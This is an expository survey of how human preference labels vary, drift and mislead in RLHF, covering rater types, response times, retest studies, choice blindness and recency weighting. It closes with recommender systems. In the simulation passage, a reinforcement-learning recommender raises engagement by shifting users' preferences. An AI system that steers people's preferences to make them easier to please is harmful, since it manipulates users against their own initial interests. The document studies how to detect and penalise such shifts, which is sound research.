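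If there are exactly two types, three labels per rater are enough in principle to find the three unknowns, which are the size of one group and each group's chance of picking A. The shares of raters who pick A once, twice and three times determine them. If the number of types is unlimited, no fixed number of labels per rater determines the average utility. The calculation also assumes that each answer is a fresh judgment. A rater who remembers her first answer and repeats it will look like someone with a very strong preference.

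Raters rarely judge the same pair three times, so researchers look for types across many different pairs. A common method is *expectation–maximisation*. It starts with a guess at what each type likes and uses it to estimate the probability that each rater belongs to each type. It then refits each type's scores with the raters weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. In the 70/30 example, a rater who has picked B once has a 61% chance of belonging to the minority, and one who has picked it three times out of three has a 95% chance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues that combines this method with DPO to infer the hidden types and fit a version of the language model to each.

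Chidambaram and colleagues also argue that binary labels can mix the preferences of different groups so that they cannot be separated without further structure, and they suggest ternary or otherwise richer feedback. Ranking three responses is one option, since it records several comparisons by the same person. Suppose half of the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. The pairs also split 50–50 if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Anonymous pairwise labels cannot distinguish these two populations, but rankings can, because everyone puts B in the middle in the first and A in the middle in the second. A developer who wants a single response that nobody ranks last would choose B for the first population and A for the second.

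### Timing the choice

People tend to decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option, so a rater's response time may show how strong the preference is, which the label leaves out. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to estimate average utility even when each anonymous rater answers only once.

Their method relies on the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of decisions in psychology. It treats a choice as a running total of noisy evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts at a speed v, which is the difference in utility between the two responses for that rater, while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater picks A when the total reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. She then picks A with probability

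1 / (1 + exp(−2bv)),

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the lead multiplied by 2b. Her average decision time is (b/v) × tanh(bv), where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 and levels off at 1 as preferences get stronger. Stronger preferences therefore mean faster decisions.

With b = 0.5, the 70/30 example keeps its original choice probabilities. The minority takes 0.12 time units on average and the majority takes 0.23. Most people who pick B belong to the fast minority, so choices of B take 0.16 units on average, and choices of A take 0.23. If all raters were alike, both choices would take equally long, because in this model a person's decision time does not depend on which option she picks. In the third population in the table, choices of A would be faster than choices of B, so decision times distinguish all three populations, which the labels alone could not do.

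Echenique and colleagues turn this into an estimate by giving each label a weight, positive for A and negative for B, that is larger in magnitude the quicker the choice. They prove that, if b is known, the average of these weights equals the average utility difference in expectation, whatever the mix of types. When b is unknown, they estimate it from the same response times, mostly the shortest ones. The method recovers the average preference but doesn't identify the individual types.

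In simulations, adding more labels eventually stopped reducing the error of the Bradley–Terry estimate, but it kept reducing the error of the response-time estimate. The researchers also reanalysed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them to get a target, and then tried to recover its direction from anonymous samples. At 5,000 choices, the response-time estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the target, compared with 0.993 to 0.994 for Bradley–Terry. Both methods did well on this task, since the response-time estimate was about 4 degrees off and the Bradley–Terry estimate about 6.5 degrees off.

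This test did not include ratings of AI responses, because the standard preference datasets do not record raters' response times. The method's assumptions would also be less likely to hold for AI responses. Raters have to read the text before they can choose, and they read at different speeds. Echenique and colleagues can correct for a reading time that is the same for everyone, but leave varying reading times to future work. They also assume that all raters share one boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. If some are hastier, the estimate of b converges to the boundary of the hastiest raters, and the method applies it to everyone. A bored rater who clicks at once will look like someone with a strong preference, and a regular user who has learned to skim might too.

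### When the same goal shapes the prompt and the label

These methods all assume that a rater's type affects only the label. That assumption can fail when users write their own prompts, as with the medical experts who asked technical questions and liked technical answers. In another example from Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, one group of raters wants helpful answers and writes ordinary requests, while another checks for harmful answers and writes prompts meant to provoke them. The file then records what safety checkers want from a dangerous-looking prompt, but not what a novelist researching a poisoning would want from it.

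Correcting for the raters' goals requires *overlap*, which means that raters with each goal must have some chance of judging every kind of text. They don't have to judge every text, as long as the texts each group judges include every combination of the features that affect their preferences, such as topic and tone. If only safety checkers see dangerous-looking prompts, the data contain no evidence of what other raters would choose for those prompts.

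Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much overlap a reward model needs. They used HH-RLHF with synthetic labels added by Siththaranjan and colleagues, so every pair had one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They built training sets of 30,000 comparisons and varied how often the prompt matched the rater's goal, from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, where the goal determines the kind of prompt. Then they tested the reward models on mismatched cases, such as a helpfulness rater judging a prompt from the harmlessness half.

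The basic model received the rater's goal as an extra input. A two-headed model learned one shared description of each text and used it to compute a separate score for each goal. An adversarial model added a penalty for making the rater's goal predictable from the shared description.

| Prompts matching the rater's goal in training | Basic model | Two-headed model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|---|
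| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The figures are accuracies on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. The adversarial model did best as long as the training data contained some mismatched examples. Without any, it did slightly worse than the basic model, though it still scored 68.4% on matched cases. A developer who tested it only on prompts like those in the training data would not have noticed the failure.

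All of the models were given each rater's goal, which real logs rarely record. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking users for the reasons behind their choices, or inferring their goals from information such as their past interactions. The second option raises the initial conditions problem again, because a user may have picked up her goal during those interactions.

### Careless users and unusual ones

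Users also differ in how carefully they choose. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers to her question and asks which she prefers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to estimate how attentive each user is without checking her individual choices. They generate the two answers with different language models, one stronger than the other. An attentive user should pick the stronger model's answer more often, while a careless one will pick each about half the time.

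Let μ be the share of comparisons that the stronger model wins when everyone pays attention, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. The chance that she picks the stronger model's response is

1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2).

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 74% of the time, a half-attentive one 62%, and an inattentive one 50%. Cai and Li jointly estimate all users' attentiveness by expectation–maximisation and drop the labels of users with low estimates.

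The choices alone cannot determine both μ and η. If raters choose the stronger model 60% of the time, it could be that everyone is fully attentive and μ is 0.6, or that the stronger model always deserves to win (μ is 1) and everyone's attentiveness is 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ separately by having engineers or language experts label a few dozen comparisons.

They tried the filter on 400 simulated users with 50 labels each and kept the 80% with the highest estimated attentiveness. They then trained a language model on the remaining labels and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model. In two tests with prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, filtering raised this win rate from 63% to 67% and from 58% to 64%. In two tests with prompts from HelpSteer3, it rose from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%. When both responses came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5,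 the filter had no information about attentiveness and the win rate stayed at 59%. Filtering by true attentiveness would have raised it to 67%.

The simulation left out differences in taste, because a single reward model made every attentive choice. A real user who reads both answers closely but likes the weaker model's style may pick that model's answer half the time. The formula then gives her an attentiveness of zero, and the filter removes her. The low-income students in the admissions example were outvoted by the majority, but their labels still counted. A filter like this could discard those labels.

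### A changed rater in a model of fixed types

Suppose a rater's preferences change while she labels 40 pairs over two months and talks to a warm assistant every evening. She picks the warmer response in 20% of the first 20 pairs and 80% of the last 20. Because she picks the warmer response half the time overall, a mixture model that assigns each rater one fixed type classifies her as indifferent to warmth. It predicts a 50% chance that she will pick the warmer response next, when 80% would be closer. If the warmer responses always came from the weaker model, Cai and Li's formula would classify her as careless. The response-time method would average her old and new preferences, and the distributional method would widen the spread of scores for warm responses.

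None of these methods uses the order of her labels, so each would give the same result if she had alternated between warm and plain from the start. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example of hidden context, in which raters' preferences depend on the month and the reward model does not use the date.

The dates on her labels would reveal this change because it happened while she was labelling. If it had happened before her first label, a mixture model would classify her as having a stable preference for warmth, and its predictions would be accurate as long as her new preference lasted.

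## The same people asked again: changed minds, noise and drift

Researchers can use the dates on a rater's labels to see that her choices changed, but she usually labels different prompts over time, so her choices may have changed only because the prompts did. A retest, in which the same person answers the same question again, avoids this problem.

*Moral Change or Noise?* reports such a retest of moral judgements. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of child dependents, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session contained 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every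 session, with the facts in a new order and the patients in random positions so that people would be less likely to recognise them.

Of the 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks. The results come from the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions. Of those 404, 318 completed at least four sessions and 132 completed all five.

The study shows how much people's answers change without exposure to an AI system. Researchers need to know this before attributing a change to a chatbot, but the study can't show whether AI shifts preferences.

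### How often the answers changed

For each repeated comparison, the researchers identified the patient a participant chose more often and counted how often she chose the other. They call this rate *response instability*. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the comparison, and was lowest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient.

These figures are larger than they look. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would go against her own majority only 34% of the time on average, because the majority is calculated from those same six answers. An instability of 20% is more than halfway to random answering.

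The researchers also found more instability when a comparison was difficult for the participant, when she weighed more facts and, to a lesser extent, when she took longer to answer. They conclude that instability is more than random noise, but the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the link with difficulty even if tastes never change. The researchers measured difficulty by how close the two patients' scores were in a model of the participant's other answers, and a noisy chooser contradicts herself most when scores are close. Under the formula, she picks the lower-scoring patient 6% of the time when the scores differ by 2.75, and 20% of the time when they differ by 1.39.

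### Separating unstable answers from unstable reasoning

To find out whether people had also changed how they decided, the researchers fitted a separate model to each participant's 60 answers in each session. The model gave a weight to each of the eight facts. They then had the models from two sessions predict her choices in 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions agreed, using

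(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models agree on 85% of comparisons and chance alone would give 50%, the score is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. A low score indicates *model instability*. The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | Pattern across sessions |
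|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer facts over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer facts over time, but started with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many facts and changed their weights a lot |

The two measures overlap. A model fitted to 60 noisy answers will pick up some of the noise, so two models of the same person will differ even if her preferences haven't changed, and they will differ more if she answers more erratically. This may partly explain why the measures had a correlation of 0.65 and why most participants were stable on both or unstable on both.

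Agreement between models fell as the time between sessions grew. Noise at a constant level would not cause that decline, so it is better evidence that some people's reasoning changed. But the correlation was only −0.12, and it pools all participants, so the longest gaps come disproportionately from the people who stayed in the study longest.

The evidence that the last group kept changing its weights is also weaker than it seems. The researchers added up the changes from one session to the next, and this running total can only rise, even if a person's models differ only because of noise.

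### What instability did to prediction

The researchers trained AI models to predict the participants' choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The 16-point gap came from a small neural network trained on each person separately. The 5-point gap came from a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together. This version predicted worse than the personal models in every group.

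Noise could explain much of this gap. If a person departs at random from her usual choice 20% of the time, even a perfect model of her tastes will be wrong 20% of the time. But constant noise should not make a model less accurate over time. When the researchers trained a personal model on one session and tested it on later ones, the error for the doubly unstable group grew with the number of questions since training in three of four cases. The reasoning of people in this group may have changed since training, or they may have become more careless.

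### Which changes an AI system should follow

The researchers argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection or greater familiarity with the problem, and ignore those that come from fatigue, wandering attention or other morally arbitrary causes. Their own results show how hard this rule is to apply. People in the first two groups came to rely on fewer facts. The later answers are the better guide if these people had worked out what mattered most to them, but the earlier answers are better if they had grown tired and taken a shortcut.

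It is also unclear why some groups' answers were unstable. If people had not yet formed their views, the researchers suggest asking them more questions and waiting for the views to settle. If people wanted to weigh every case on many factors, the system could follow their current preferences and point out the contradictions. The researchers conclude that choices alone, even from several sessions, can't show which explanation applies, and they recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

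Choices can still rule out some explanations if people answer each question twice per session. The table below shows how often a person's two answers would differ under four simple explanations.

| Account | Both answers from one session | Answers from two sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste: picks A 90% of the time | 18% | 18% |
| No opinion: picks A 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| Changed mind: picks A 90% of the time, then 10% | 18% | 82% |
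| Daily mood: 90% or 10%, redrawn at random each session | 18% | 50% |

More disagreement between sessions than within them suggests that something changed in between. A third session helps distinguish a changed mind from changing moods, because someone who changed her mind once will keep to her new choice, while someone whose answers depend on her mood will keep switching. The kidney study has the repeated questions needed for this comparison, but its stability score pools all of a person's answers. The test also requires people not to remember what they said 20 minutes earlier. If they do, they will seem consistent within a session and changeable between sessions even if their tastes are fixed.

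### Answers without an opinion behind them

People often answer questions they have no opinion about, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that preference labels contain many non-attitudes. They analysed PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses on a 100-point scale. They compared pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a conflict when the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of their pairs.

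Similar prompts do not make a fair retest, because raters scored the responses, and two responses to the same prompt can differ in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues list 136 conflicting pairs. The prompts were identical in 135 of them, but the responses were identical in only 65, and in only 44 of those 65 did both responses come from the same model. In about half of the conflicts, then, the rater had given different scores to different responses, so the conflicts do not show that the typical rater contradicts herself more than half the time.

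A check that Ghafouri and colleagues offer as reassurance supports the same conclusion. They varied how similar two prompts had to be and found conflicts in 54.0% of pairs under the loosest rule and 54.8% when the prompts were identical. If raters were contradicting themselves about similar material, conflicts should become rarer as the material becomes more alike. The totals are also hard to reconcile. At the same similarity threshold, there are 136 conflicts among 683 pairs (19.9%) in the main analysis but 24,138 among 43,933 (54.9%) in the check. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

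The 44 exact repeats are a fair retest, and some of the scores differ widely. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. But we can't tell from these cases how common inconsistency is, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and do not report how many exact repeats received similar scores.

The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences that the rater constructed on the spot, 4 as mistakes such as not reading the response, and 1 as a real but unsettled preference. They judged for themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a stable view of the content, so it is unsurprising that they classified every conflict over greetings and other generic content as a non-attitude. None of the categories covers a settled preference that changed. If a rater had started to expect more from a chatbot between two scores,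 the researchers would still have had to put the conflict in one of the four.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. They compared raters by how much their scores varied within a topic, such as self-harm, relative to how much they varied overall. In a simulation with five raters per prompt, using only the steadier half of the raters changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts. The steadier raters also tended to judge prompts more harmful. But variation within a topic is not a retest either, and a rater who distinguishes dangerous questions about self-harm from protective ones will vary more than someone who marks them all as dangerous. Removing the rater who makes that distinction may remove a more permissive view rather than noise.

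### Answers that people construct when asked

People sometimes form a judgement only when asked, based on whatever seems important at that moment. Such a judgement falls between a settled preference and no opinion at all, and it can be sincere and still change with the wording. In PluriHarms, one rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and a score of 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

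The average scores help separate an effect of wording from individual noise. The first reactor prompt averaged 79.6 and the second 64.7, so the wording seems to have shifted scores in one direction, unless raters saw a real difference in danger. For two prompts about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the differences mostly cancelled out.

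In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold to a choice they have just made. Fifty people compared pairs of AI responses, picked the better one and explained why on the next page. On four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected and labeled it as their choice. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is known as the morning star. She then saw the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and praised it as specific and accurate.

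This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because a normal labelling system records the original click and doesn't swap anything. The second page also showed only one response, so participants had to remember unfamiliar text to notice the swap, and some may have noticed without saying so. Some participants' explanations matched the response they had originally chosen, even though they reported nothing unusual. The experiment shows that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a settled preference, which is a problem for the proposal to collect reasons alongside choices. Wu would have had to show people the same pairs again to find out whether the preferences themselves were unstable.

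Wu also cites earlier experiments in which people whose choices between faces had been swapped carried the false preference into later choices, and people whose political answers had been reversed changed their voting intentions. Wu did not test whether this also happens with AI responses, but if it does, a system that wrongly tells a user "you prefer warm answers" could lead the user to prefer them.

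Developers' usual checks may miss unstable labels. Wu trained two reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses was more sensitive, halving when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for the other. The Bradley–Terry formula explains why the gap can shrink while accuracy barely changes. If a response should win 90% of the time and 10% of all labels are reversed at random, it wins 82% of the time. Its lead in score falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but it still ranks first. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than reversing them on the clearest 30%. The kidney participants also contradicted themselves most on close comparisons.

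### Changing the answers while the goal stays the same

Training and instructions can change raters' answers without changing what they value. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed this in a simple driving game. The researchers taught every participant the same scoring rules, in which each move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the goal earned 50. Participants then saw two short stretches of driving and said which they preferred.

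People can sensibly answer in at least two ways. Suppose one car takes two steps away from the goal and picks up a coin, while the other takes two steps towards the goal. The first has scored −1 and the second −2, so the first is ahead. But the first car now has four more steps to go than the second, and will finish 3 points behind if both drive perfectly from there. Someone who counts points so far will prefer the first car, and someone who judges the quality of the driving will prefer the second, even though both people want the highest final score.

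The researchers randomly assigned people to learn one of these two methods or neither. Those who learned a method gave answers that fitted it significantly better than the control group's did. Displaying the relevant number next to each stretch of driving had the same effect, even though the researchers did not tell people to use it. Rewording the question also moved answers towards the intended method, but the effect was significant only for some methods and versions of the game.

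The choices changed while everyone's goal stayed the same, and random assignment rules out existing differences between people as the cause. So if a company rewrites its rater guidelines in March, its labels may change suddenly that month, and comparing raters before and after would not show whether their tastes had changed.

The effect of training did not always carry over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in the driving game and then tested them in a game set in space. People who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to judge the quality of play answered much like the control group. The researchers suspect that the second method, which was harder, had tired people out. Neither game involved judging chatbot replies, a task in which people bring their own goals and nobody can check their answers against a known score.

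### The condition of the rater

Fatigue and distress might also affect preference labels. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that raters who work under prolonged strain may come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and they propose a way to look for such effects. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence that it affects preference raters.

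They use a simple model to show why the effect, if it exists, might not average out. Suppose raters give 20% of labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the comforting response. The overall preference for that response rises by 0.20 × 15 = 3 points, however many labels the company collects. If the two responses would otherwise have tied, the reward model scores the comforting one 0.12 higher.

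Training the language model can magnify this lead. In the idealised version they analyse, training multiplies the odds of the comforting response by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to the original. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. All these numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the size of the effect.

The most direct test would check whether raters favour validating responses more as they see more distressing material. This requires companies' records of who labelled what and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk would also look for changes within a work session and changes that affect many raters at once. Their hypothesis would lose support if the labels stayed stable after accounting for topic, model version and guideline changes.

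They also plan a pilot with public models, comparing three training stages of one model on 200 prompts. The pilot would check whether their measures of comforting language work and whether such language is concentrated in replies to distressed users. Even a positive result would not show whether raters' strain was the cause. The model's developers used GPT-4o to judge the newly generated preference pairs, so any change between the stages could have come from an AI judge.

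### Drift in the average when nobody changes

All of these explanations involve a person who answers differently. The average can also drift when every person stays the same. Suppose 100 users choose the warm assistant 90% of the time and another 100 choose it 10% of the time. The average is 50%. Half of the second group then leave, perhaps because the product has become too warm for them. The new average is

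(100 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.1) / 150 = 63.3%.

A chart of weekly averages would show warmth becoming 13 percentage points more popular, although no user's preference has changed. The company can check this by looking only at the 150 people who stayed. Their average was already 63.3% before the others left.

Departures can also hide a real change. Suppose instead that the 100 users who disliked warmth come to choose it 30% of the time, while 50 of those who liked it leave. The average is then (50 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.3) / 150 = 50%, the same as before, even though 100 of the 150 remaining users have changed.

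Following the same people solves the first problem, but the results apply only to those who stay. If users tend to leave after they turn against warmth, a company that studies only the remaining users will miss the change. The kidney study has a similar limitation, because only a third of the people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. If people with unsettled views were more likely to drop out, the study understates how often answers change.

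Dropout may also have affected the finding that people relied on fewer facts in later sessions. At most 132 of the 404 participants contributed to the fifth session. If people who used few facts from the start were more likely to stay, the average would fall even if nobody simplified their reasoning. Comparing each person's later sessions with their first would rule this out.

### Giving recent labels more weight

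One practical response to drift is to give new labels more weight than old ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* cites a 2024 version of DPO by Son and colleagues that does this, called *non-stationary direct preference optimisation* (NS-DPO). A simple way to weight labels by age is to multiply each label's contribution to the loss by γ^a, where a is the label's age and γ is just below 1. If γ is 0.9 per week, a label from last week counts 90% as much as a new one, and a label from ten weeks ago counts 35% as much.

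For the rater who chose the warmer response in 20% of her first 20 pairs and 80% of her last 20, the model without weights estimates that she prefers warmth 50% of the time. If each label counts for 90% as much as the next one, and her warm choices are spread evenly within each half, the estimate rises to about 73%. This is much closer to her current 80%, but it is less precise, because the 40 weighted labels carry only about as much information as 18 equally weighted ones. A smaller γ would make the estimate adjust faster to changes in her preferences, but would also make it noisier. For a rater whose tastes never changed, the weights would only add noise.

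Weighting by date treats all changes alike. In the departure example, it would move the estimate from 50% towards 63%. This would help the company predict what its remaining users will choose, but the shift would not reflect a change in taste. If raters grow more tired over a project, the method gives the most weight to the labels they made when they were most tired. If the company has rewritten its guidelines, the method gradually replaces answers to the old instructions with answers to the new ones.

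*Moral Change or Noise?* therefore recommends giving recent labels more weight only when the system should follow the change, and otherwise using methods that tolerate noise. Developers can't tell which case they are in by tuning γ. They could choose the value that best predicts next month's labels, but accurate prediction requires only that the change lasts, whatever caused it. If the assistant itself had made users want more warmth, the weighted model would learn the new preference sooner.

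## Recommender systems: modelling how preferences move

Giving recent labels more weight helps a model follow a rater whose preferences have changed, but it doesn't predict how those preferences will change next or how they would have changed under a different system. Recommender systems choose which videos, products or posts a website shows each user. Researchers who study these systems have tried to predict both by treating a preference as a hidden quantity and learning from usage logs how it changes.

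Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) set out a method in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* meant to let companies estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before launching it. They tested the method only on simulated users, and later work questioned both how those users' preferences changed and which changes the method treated as safe.

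### Forecasting from a log

At each step the recommender shows a user a list of items, called a *slate*, and she picks one. Each item has its own list of numbers, x, that describes it, and a list of the same length, u, describes her preferences at that moment. The value of an item to her is u·x, calculated by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Her preferences are part of a larger internal state, which may also include beliefs, and this state changes after each slate in a way the analyst doesn't know.

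The analyst sees slates and choices but never u, and so needs a rule that connects them. Carroll and colleagues assume a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for more than two options:

P(she picks x) is proportional to (x's share of the slate) × exp(β × u·x).

The number β measures how consistently she picks the items she values most.

A neural network then takes her past slates and choices as input and estimates a probability distribution over her next preferences. The choice rule converts this estimate into a prediction of her next pick, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the picks in the log. The training data doesn't include her preferences, but the network has to estimate them because it can predict her choices only through the choice rule.

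To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the analyst starts from a user's real history and uses the network to estimate her preferences. The new recommender produces a slate, and the analyst samples a simulated choice from it using the choice rule, adds both the slate and the choice to her history, and repeats the process. Many such runs give a range of possible futures. The simulated histories may be unlike any in the log, so Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different recommenders will help. However, even a very large log of actions may not reveal what people prefer.

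The result also depends heavily on the choice rule. If a user's β rises from 1 to 4 and the analyst assumes it stayed at 1, the analyst will conclude that the gaps in value between items have quadrupled, when the user has only become more consistent. Carroll and colleagues found that their estimates were still good under one wrong choice rule. They suggest comparing rules by how well each predicts choices, but that can't distinguish a change in values from a change in consistency here, because both explanations predict the same choices.

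### What counts as a safe shift

A forecast that preferences will change doesn't show whether the change is harmful. Carroll and colleagues name some changes they are willing to trust, which they call *safe shifts*, rather than trying to define harm. They then flag recommenders that take users far from these shifts.

They use two benchmarks, the user's initial preferences and the "natural" preferences she would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, which stands in for having no recommender. To measure the distance from a benchmark, they take the items she chose under the new recommender, add up their value under her current preferences, and subtract their value under the benchmark preferences. A large difference means she has come to like things she would not otherwise have liked.

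The penalty uses the same quantities. Carroll and colleagues train the recommender on the value of items under users' current preferences, and add the value of those items under their initial and natural preferences, with equal weight on all three.

### What the simulation found

Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 simulated histories of ten choices each and trained the network on 7,500 of them. They represented each user's preference as a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. They wrote the rule for how preferences change by hand, adapting a 2021 economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences and lean towards ones that will be easier to satisfy. They also made users choose more consistently in two regions of the circle. This created an incentive for recommenders to push users towards those regions, because more consistent users are easier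 to please.

They compared a *myopic* recommender, which maximises the value of the next choice, with a *reinforcement learning* recommender, which is trained by trial and error to maximise the total value over the whole history.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
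| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learner did best on users' current preferences, the usual measure of engagement, by moving users into one region of the circle. Judged by users' initial preferences, the same items were worthless overall. The penalty reduced the distance from natural preferences from 8.58 to 0.71.

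Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which left the penalised system below the myopic one. The penalised system's users also chose items that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones (6.21 against 5.28), so the system was protecting their old preferences partly by serving their new ones less well.

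These figures come from recommenders that were trained on the simulated users themselves and scored using the true rules of change. A company would have to use the learned user model for both training and scoring. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the penalised system still scored higher, but the user model greatly overrated the unpenalised one. Its estimated sum was 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and its estimated value under natural preferences was +1.48, when the true value was −1.83. The estimated sum for the penalised system was close, at 15.15 against a true figure of 15.52. A company would have chosen the right system but badly underestimated how far the other one moved people.

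Carroll and colleagues say they can't guarantee similar results with real users, whose preferences probably change in more complicated ways. They also acknowledge that they set up the simulation to reward manipulation, and that having to specify a choice rule is a crucial limitation.

### Three ways taste might move

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues objected to the hand-written rule the same year. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), they point out that Carroll and colleagues never discuss whether people choose their preferences this way when they use a recommender. Curmei and colleagues propose starting from effects psychologists have documented, and write equations for three. In each equation, p is the user's preference, v is the item she sees, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the preference changes.

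*Mere exposure* means that people come to like what they see often. The preference moves part of the way towards each item:

change in p = γ × (v − p).

*Hedonic adaptation* means that feelings return to a baseline b, whatever the recommender shows:

change in p = γ × (b − p).

*Operant conditioning* means that people turn towards things that went better than expected and away from things that went worse. If s is the surprise, then

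change in p = γ × |s| × (v − p) after a good surprise, and γ × |s| × (−v − p) after a bad one.

The surprise compares the user's latest rating with a weighted average of her earlier ones. (The printed formula subtracts the latest rating from the average, but the paper's account of the simulations only makes sense the other way round.)

Curmei and colleagues use the example of Alice, who doesn't like sports but gets sports recommendations. Suppose her liking for sports is −0.5, a sports clip has a value of 1, and γ is 0.1. Under mere exposure, one clip raises her liking to −0.35 and ten raise it to +0.48. Under hedonic adaptation, if −0.5 is her baseline, her liking stays there however many clips she sees. Under conditioning, the result depends on her recent ratings. If they averaged 0, the clip disappoints her and her liking falls to −0.52. If they averaged −1, the clip is a pleasant surprise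 and her liking rises to −0.43.

The three effects also look different over time. In simulations with a recommender that always offered the item it expected the user to rate highest, mere exposure moved her preference to that item and kept it there. Conditioning produced cycles in which her enthusiasm grew as long as items beat her expectations. Once her expectations had risen to match the items, a small disappointment could start a decline that ended with her losing interest. Curmei and colleagues found no reports of such cycles in the psychological literature, so their formula for conditioning may be wrong.

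A safe-shift benchmark means something different under each theory. If mere exposure is the only effect and γ is 0.1, a recommender that picks at random pulls everyone towards the average of all the items, and after 20 items a user keeps about 12% of her original preference. Her near-average preferences then count as her "natural" ones, so a recommender that kept a jazz fan's taste for jazz would count as having shifted her preferences. If hedonic adaptation is the only effect, every recommender leaves users with the same preferences, so the distance from natural preferences is always zero.

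The experiments that Curmei and colleagues review don't settle which theory to use. When people repeatedly saw pictures of invented products, each extra showing raised their rating of the product's shape by about 0.2 points on a 7-point attractiveness scale. But when people looked at paintings for three 15-second periods, their happiness with the paintings fell by about 12 points out of 100. Most of the exposures were short, and Curmei and colleagues did not fit their equations to data from a real recommender.

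They also show that a recommender can score better on common measures of success, such as ratings and variety, by shifting users' preferences. If tastes are fixed, a standard recommender gives the best possible trade-off between the two. When preferences shift through mere exposure, a different recommender beat it on both by offering only items that lay in the direction the user's preferences had just moved. This moved users through the range of tastes faster, so they consumed more varied items and rated them highly.

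### When a recommendation informs

All of these models explain a changed choice by a changed preference. But a recommendation can also work through a belief update.

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tested this in a field experiment on MovieLens, reported in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*. They registered the design and main hypotheses in advance. MovieLens is a non-commercial website that predicts how users will rate films, and it comes from a research group at the University of Minnesota. Users watch the films elsewhere and come back to rate them.

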